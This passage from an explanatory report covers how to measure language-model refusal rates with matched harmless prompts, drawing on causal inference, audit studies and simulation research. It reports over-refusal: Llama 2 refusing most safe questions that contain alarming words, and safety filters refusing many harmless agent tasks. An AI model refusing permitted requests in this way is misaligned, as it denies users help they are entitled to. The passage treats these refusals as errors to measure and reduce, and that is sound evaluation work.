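Even the 50 points can't be attributed to harmfulness alone, because the benign prompts with alarming words might be mostly about computing and video games, while the harmful ones are about violence and drugs. If the developer adds harmless questions about violence, such as why a historical massacre took place, and the model refuses 60% of them, the remaining gap is only 30 points. Matching the prompts more closely on difficulty or length could change it again. The 30 points for vocabulary are also uncertain, because prompts with alarming words may be on more sensitive topics than general prompts. These figures also can't show whether vocabulary matters more or less when the request is harmful.

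The prompts in the second row are harmless and the model should answer them, so the 40% is an error rate, regardless of what causes the gap. The developer can reduce that rate by training on good answers to such prompts, while checking that the 90% doesn't fall too far.

The table shows much less about the harmful prompts. If the policy is to refuse all of them, the model fails on 10%, but that follows from the policy, not from the benign rows. Even if harmfulness accounted for all 50 points, the developer would know only how often harm makes this model refuse. The figures don't show what a good refusal looks like or whether some of the harmful prompts deserved a partial answer.

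### What the counterpart's answer can support

A benign counterpart is most useful for detecting refusals triggered by particular words, because in those cases the evaluator knows how the model should respond. When Röttger and colleagues tested Llama 2 with its original system prompt, it fully refused 38% of the safe questions in XSTest, including 24 of the 25 that used alarming words in a safe setting, such as how to build a weapon in the game Minecraft. They suggest that the model had learned to react to words like "kill" regardless of the rest of the sentence. Failing such a test reveals a specific fault, but they warn that passing doesn't rule it out, since 250 short questions cover only a few of the ways a safe question can resemble a harmful one.

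The right response to a benign prompt is also the same for every system, which makes comparisons between systems easy to interpret. In *MEMBRANE*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) used AgentHarm's harmless tasks to test safety filters, which screen requests before they reach a model. Existing filters led to refusals on 28% to 85% of the tasks. The researchers' own filter, which stores a description of what to allow next to each description of what to block, reduced that to between 7% and 14%. The main models in Andriushchenko and colleagues' study almost never refused these tasks, so the high rates come from the filters rather than from anything dangerous in the tasks.

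Counterparts can also give evidence that a model is able to do a similar task. In the tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 89.9% on the harmless tasks that it didn't refuse, so it could usually search, read pages and send emails in the right order. This score is evidence about the harmful tasks only to the extent that they need the same skills. Reporting a lost passport to a consulate requires a search and an email, but no knowledge of how forgers work.

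A benign counterpart gives a rough standard for tone and format. If a model answers ordinary questions about medicines in warm, plain sentences but refuses dangerous ones with a curt stock phrase, the developer can see the contrast and may want to fix it. A counterpart on the same topic may also supply some of the text. For example, a model that declines to write an attack on the border force could offer a factual account of what the force did, and the response to the benign prompt would be a good starting point.

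A benign counterpart can't supply the ideal answer to the harmful prompt. Suppose a user asks how much of a common painkiller would be fatal. The obvious counterpart is a question about how much is safe to take for a headache, and a good response gives the dose and the daily limit. A good response to the first user would take into account that they may be in danger, be kindly worded and direct them to people who can help immediately. The dosage answer does none of this, and sampling more answers to the benign prompt wouldn't produce one that does. A clinician could write the response to the harmful prompt, or the developer could sample one with clinical guidance in the prompt and have a clinician check it.

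## How can confounding by prompt content be reduced or bounded?

Even if two prompts differ in only one stated detail, the model may fill in the unstated details differently for each. Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, had a language model play shoppers in a pricing experiment and found that raising a product's price also changed the details the model filled in about the shop, the product and the shopper's past.

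### What a new price brings with it

The experiment covered 40 supermarket products, such as a 12-pack of Coca-Cola, at 11 prices each, from zero to twice the regular price. The prompt gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the current price and a blank to fill in, such as what the shopper had paid last time. When the current price was higher, the model filled in higher past prices, higher prices for a competing brand and later expiry dates.

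These guesses are sensible for ordinary shops, where an expensive shop tends to charge more for everything. But in an experiment, the price a researcher picks today can't change what the shopper paid last month.

Gui and Toubia then asked the model whether the shopper would buy the product, and asked 991 people from a representative American sample a similar question. People bought less as the price rose, but the model's simulated purchases rose at first and then fell, even when the researchers left out the price of zero.

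*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) gives the condition that fails here. Let $A$ be the treatment, $L$ the attributes that the prompt states about a simulated user, and $X$ all of the user's attributes, stated or not. The comparison is fair only if

$$P(X \mid A=1, L) = P(X \mid A=0, L)$$

In experiments with human subjects, random assignment prevents this confounding because people have their attributes before the experiment begins. A simulated user has no unstated attributes until the model infers them, partly from the treatment.

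Pairs of harmful and benign prompts have the same weakness. Suppose one prompt is "Which cleaning products are dangerous to mix?" and the other is "Which cleaning products are safe to mix?" Neither describes the user, but the model may infer that the first comes from someone planning harm and the second from someone cleaning their home. That inference is part of the effect if the developer wants to know how the wording changes the response, but it is a confounder if the developer wants the effect of the request alone, with the same user in both cases.

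### Stating what the prompt leaves open

One way to reduce confounding is to put the missing facts in the prompt. Gui and Toubia gave the model 500 invented shoppers per product, each with details such as age, income and household size. This brought the model's purchases closer to people's but didn't remove the confounding.

For Coca-Cola, Gui and Toubia also fixed the competing brand's price at \$8.26, the regular price of the Coke. The simulated shoppers then always bought Coke when it cost the same as its rival or less, and never when it cost more. Real shoppers often don't check the rival's price, and some prefer Coke. Gui and Toubia call the simulated shoppers' behavior focalism, the tendency to give a detail too much weight because it was mentioned.

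They measured how added detail affected the model's accuracy, using a second group of people who had answered the same pricing questions and many others. With 14 demographic facts in the prompt, the model's purchase rates differed from people's by 22.5 percentage points on average. Adding a score for how readily each person spends money cut the error to 9.7 points. With further traits, such as risk aversion and numeracy, the error rose to 20.3 points at 25 facts and was 19.3 at 30. They suggest focalism as the reason. But they added the traits in only one order, so the rise might be due to a few unhelpful traits rather than the number of traits.

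A developer with a refusal test could use the fill-in-the-blank prompts to have the model guess the user's age, job and purpose for each prompt in a pair. If the guesses differ, the developer can state those facts in both prompts and leave the rest unchanged. This relies on the model's guesses matching what it assumes when it isn't asked, and they may not match.

### Telling the model about the experiment

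Gui and Toubia trace the problem to ambiguous prompts. "The product is priced at \$5. Would you buy it?" could be read as a question about what a shopper would do if a researcher set the price at \$5, or about what shoppers do where the price happens to be \$5. In Judea Pearl's notation, these are $P(Y \mid do(D))$ and $P(Y \mid D)$, where $Y$ is the purchase and $D$ the price. The two questions have different right answers, so no model can answer both correctly from the same prompt. More detail can add to the ambiguity, because a prompt that mentions a health article, the sugar content and a soda tax doesn't show which of them the researcher changed.

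Their preferred remedy is unblinding, which means describing the experiment to the model. They tell it that the survey draws its price at random from a stated range, and that the customer sees one price and knows nothing about the design. Unblinding reduced the error for every GPT model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. GPT-4o-mini's error fell from 53.2 to 39.7 percentage points, which is a useful improvement, but its predictions were still very poor.

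The two prompts also give the model different roles. It is a customer in the blinded prompt and an expert predicting a customer's answer in the unblinded one, so some of the improvement may come from the new role. Testing a blinded expert prompt would help separate the effect of the role from the effect of unblinding.

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that explicit experimental framing can alter the psychological process that researchers want to simulate. The risk seems greater in a refusal test, where the model's own behaviour is the subject. A model may respond differently when its prompt says it comes from a safety experiment than when the prompt appears to come from a user who wants help.

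### The older problem with matched pairs

Economists had already debated the use of matched pairs in hiring studies. In an audit study, researchers send an employer two applicants with matched qualifications but of different races; in a correspondence study, they send paper applications instead. Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, reviewed audits from three American cities. Chicago employers treated 86% of 197 pairs alike, offered a job to only the white applicant in 9.6%, and to only the Black applicant in 4.5%. The gap was wider in Washington (19.1% and 5.8%) and reversed in Denver (4.8% and 8.3%). Heckman saw little sign of pervasive discrimination in these figures, and argued that even the gaps might be misleading.

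Most researchers regard such studies as the best evidence of discrimination available, according to Neumark, in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*. But he takes seriously a criticism that Heckman and Peter Siegelman made in 1993. Suppose an employer makes an offer whenever an applicant's perceived productivity exceeds a threshold $c$. Productivity is the sum of the matched qualifications, $x^*$, and other traits that the study does not control. These other traits average zero in both groups but vary more in one of them. If they follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_g$ in group $g$, the chance of an offer is

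$$P(\text{offer} \mid g) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{x^* - c}{\sigma_g}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The employer uses the same threshold for everyone, so there is no discrimination. The table uses the standard deviations from Heckman's figures.

| Matched qualifications | Offers when $\sigma_g = 1$ | Offers when $\sigma_g = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| One point below the threshold | 16% | 25% |
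| At the threshold | 50% | 50% |
| One point above the threshold | 84% | 75% |

A study with weak applicants would find discrimination against the less variable group, because weak applicants need unusually good traits elsewhere to get an offer, and such traits are more common in the more variable group. A study with strong applicants would find discrimination against the more variable group. The same mechanism can also hide real discrimination.

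Matching can also magnify the effect of small differences. When two applicants have equal main qualifications, their remaining differences decide the outcome. Neumark notes that traits only weakly related to productivity can then produce large biases.

A refusal is also a kind of threshold decision, since a model is more likely to refuse a request that appears riskier. Suppose "I'm a student" gives a model less information about the user's purpose than "I'm a chemist", although the two users seem equally risky on average. The model could then refuse the student more often than the chemist on mild requests and less often on alarming ones. A developer who tested only mild requests would wrongly conclude that the model treats students as riskier overall.

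Neumark proposes varying the matched qualifications as well. Suppose a year of experience adds equally to perceived productivity in both groups. The formula divides that gain by $\sigma_g$, so experience will have a weaker effect in the group whose other traits vary more. Comparing the two effects gives the ratio of the standard deviations, which the researcher can use to correct for the difference. For prompts, this would mean testing each pair at several levels of severity. The correction assumes that the threshold model and the chosen distribution are right, and that added severity means the same thing whoever the user is.

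### Crossing the factors

In a factorial design, the researcher tests every combination of factors instead of changing one at a time. Gui and Toubia used one to study unblinding in training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on their human survey, mixed with an irrelevant record of Amazon purchases. They described the experiment in the training prompts, the test prompts, both or neither, and tested on kinds of product left out of training. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

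| | Tested without the description | Tested with it |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained without the description** | 23.3 | 12.6 |
| **Trained with it** | 14.5 | 12.0 |

Compared with leaving the description out of both training and testing, adding it only at the test stage saves 10.7 points and adding it only in training saves 8.8. Adding it at both stages saves 11.3 points, so either change alone achieves most of the combined saving. The two separate savings add up to 19.5 points.

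The invented refusal example had no harmful requests in ordinary words, and the same design adds them. Suppose the model refuses 70% of these requests and the other three figures stay the same.

| | Ordinary words | Alarming words |
|---|---|---|
| **Benign** | 10% | 40% |
| **Harmful** | 70% | 90% |

Alarming words are now associated with a refusal rate 30 points higher among benign prompts but only 20 points higher among harmful ones. The gap between harmful and benign prompts is therefore 60 points in ordinary words and 50 in alarming ones, and a developer should report both. The 70% refusal rate for harmful prompts in ordinary words is also worth reporting, because it means the model does not refuse 30% of them.

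Every prompt should state some value for each factor being varied. If one prompt says "I'm a pharmacist" and the other doesn't mention a job, the comparison mixes the effect of the job with the effect of mentioning a job. It would be better for the second prompt to say "I'm an accountant." *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) discusses similar survey experiments, in which everyone reads the same background but only the treatment group reads about, say, a politician's corruption. It treats them as a special case because the extra information affects readers' attention.

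Factorial designs grow quickly, since five factors with two levels each require 32 versions of every prompt. Some combinations also make no sense, such as a harmless request for a working bomb.

### Using several counterparts

When a developer uses only one benign counterpart, its incidental features also affect the comparison. Yang and colleagues borrow three options from epidemiology for treatments that come in several versions. Researchers can define the treatment more narrowly until the versions no longer differ in effect, test many versions and show that the effect is stable across them, or find conditions under which an average over versions is meaningful.

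Trying many versions is easiest with prompts. Suppose a model refuses 90% of requests for bomb-making instructions, 5% of questions about baking bread, 35% about demolishing chimneys and 55% about the history of explosives. The gap is 85, 55 or 35 points, depending on which of the other topics bomb-making is compared with. The average is about 58 points, but it would change if the developer added another baking question, so the range is more informative.

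A gap that stays stable across counterparts would be more encouraging, but it rules out only explanations based on features that vary among them. If every counterpart is shorter than the harmful prompt, length could still explain the gap, no matter how many counterparts the developer tries.

### Matching on measured features

A developer can also search a large collection for harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones in length, topic, difficulty and number of alarming words, instead of writing counterparts. Guo and colleagues used both approaches with texts written for human readers. They rewrote posts to sound angrier, and they compared existing five-star product reviews with one- and two-star reviews of the same type of product. Rewriting keeps more of the text the same but relies on the rewriter to change only the intended attribute. Guo and colleagues advise anyone using their method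 to check this, for example with human annotators.

Matching accounts only for measured features, so the audit critique still applies to the rest. Close matching also leaves fewer prompts to compare. In the datasets Wang and colleagues studied, simple word counts could usually distinguish malicious prompts from benign ones, so few of the malicious prompts are likely to have a benign match with similar wording. The developer therefore has to choose between matching a few unusual prompts closely and matching most prompts loosely.

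### Estimating the effect of one part of a text

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, turn this choice into quantities that a researcher can estimate. They divide a text into a focal attribute, $a$, which is 1 or 0, and everything else, $c$. In film scripts, for example, humour tends to come with optimism, so comparing funny scripts with unfunny ones mixes the two. The isolated effect uses the same distribution of everything else, $P^*$, on both sides:

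$$\tau^* = E_{c \sim P^*}\big[\,Y(1, c) - Y(0, c)\,\big]$$

A complete description of $c$ would be too long to use, so the researcher uses a shorter one, $c_s$, such as counts of certain kinds of words or a language model's numerical representation of the text. Anything $c_s$ leaves out can distort the estimate, a problem called omitted-variable bias.

Two measures describe the quality of $c_s$, and for both of them smaller is better. Fidelity, $\sigma^2$, is the average squared error when a model predicts the outcome from $a$ and $c_s$. Overlap, $\nu^2$, is the average squared weight, where a text's weight is 1 divided by the probability of its value of $a$ given $c_s$. If that probability is close to zero for some texts, a few of them will dominate the estimate. The bias then has a limit:

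$$|\text{bias}| \le \sigma\,\nu\,C_Y\,C_D$$

The researcher chooses $C_Y$, how much the omitted features could add to the prediction of the outcome, and $C_D$, how much they could add to the weights. If the product $C_Y C_D$ exceeds the robustness value, $|\hat\tau|/(\sigma\nu)$, the effect could have the opposite sign from the estimate $\hat\tau$.

Recording more about each text usually improves fidelity but worsens overlap. Overlap suffers because $a$ becomes easier to predict from the rest of the description, and fewer comparable texts remain.

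### Two tests of the method

Lin and colleagues first used Amazon reviews with simulated "helpful" votes, which they generated from ten categories of words plus noise, so they knew each category's true effect. They then estimated that effect while adjusting for two to nine of the other categories. Adjusting for more categories improved fidelity and worsened overlap, as expected, but on balance it brought the estimates closer to the truth. This was an easy test, because the categories available for adjustment were the ones that had produced the votes.

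The second test used Reddit posts by people taking one of two weight-loss drugs, semaglutide or tirzepatide. The outcome was whether the writer had lost more than 5% of their starting weight, and a clinical trial supplied the true difference between the drugs. The researchers tried many descriptions of the posts. Nearly all gave an estimate with the right sign, but every 95% confidence interval included both the true difference and zero.

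The measures helped explain which descriptions did badly. MPNet, a language model that represents each post as a long list of numbers, had by far the worst overlap. Shortening the list to 200 numbers improved the overlap and moved the estimate inside the trial's confidence interval. For some descriptions, the estimate of $\nu^2$ was negative, which is impossible for an average of squares. The researchers attribute this to noise but warn that it can also indicate a severe lack of overlap.

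Choosing $C_Y$ and $C_D$ is the weak point of the method, since nobody has measured the omitted features. Lin and colleagues calibrated them by leaving out information they knew mattered. They removed categories such as exercise and healing from one of the best descriptions and measured how much predictive power it lost. Then they masked the drug names, body weights and words like "gain" and "loss" in the posts. Even an omission as serious as the masking would not have changed the sign of the estimate, but the confidence interval included zero, so sampling error alone could account for the estimate.

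### Bounding the refusal gap

Return to the 50-point gap between harmful prompts and benign prompts with the same alarming words. Suppose the developer believes that an unmatched factor, such as topic, could move refusals by at most 15 points in either direction. The effect of harmfulness then lies between 35 and 65 points:

$$50 - 15 = 35, \qquad 50 + 15 = 65$$

Lin and colleagues' formula gives the same range with plausible values. Suppose the typical error in predicting refusals is $\sigma = 0.4$, and each prompt's measured features put its probability of being harmful at either 80% or 20%. Then $\nu = 2.5$ and $\sigma\nu = 1$, so setting $C_Y C_D = 0.15$ gives a margin of 15 points. The robustness value is 0.5, so the omitted features would have to be more than three times as influential as assumed before the effect could disappear.

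Now suppose the developer records much more about each prompt, so that the probabilities become 98% and 2% and $\sigma$ falls to 0.35. Then $\nu$ rises to about 7.1, and the same value of $C_Y C_D$ gives a margin of 37.5 points, so the bound is much wider even though the extra features improved the predictions.

The range depends on the assumption that unmatched factors account for at most 15 points. In the earlier version of this example, the model refused 60% of harmless questions about violence, 20 points more than for other harmless prompts with alarming words. A developer who had seen that result couldn't defend a limit of 15, and a limit of 20 would widen the range to between 30 and 70. Vocabulary, which the developer measured, was associated with a difference of 30 points. If an unmatched factor could matter as much, the range would be 20 to 80. Unmatched factors would have to account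 for 50 points to explain the whole gap.

Sampling error widens the range further. With 100 prompts in each set, the 50-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points. Adding this to the 15 points allowed for confounding by prompt content gives a cautious range of 24 to 76 points. Testing more prompts would reduce the sampling error but not the confounding.

### Requests without a harmless counterpart

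None of these tools helps when no comparable harmless prompt exists, as with a request for working bomb instructions. Overlap then fails, so the weight for a harmless version and the bound are both infinite.

A cruder description of the prompt can hide this problem. Lin and colleagues consider overlap a reasonable assumption in practice, because no description of the rest of a text is complete. But if a developer records only that a prompt is short, concerns chemistry and asks for instructions, many harmless prompts will match the bomb request, including questions about making soap. Measured overlap will look adequate only because the description omits everything that made the request dangerous.

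For such requests, the reference has to come from a stated norm or a human judgement. A written policy might direct the model to decline, give no partial steps and offer to discuss how governments regulate explosives. Reviewers can write responses that follow the policy, and other reviewers can check them. If the reviewers disagree about whether the model may explain why a particular historical device failed, whoever is responsible for the policy has to decide, because more sampling won't resolve the disagreement.
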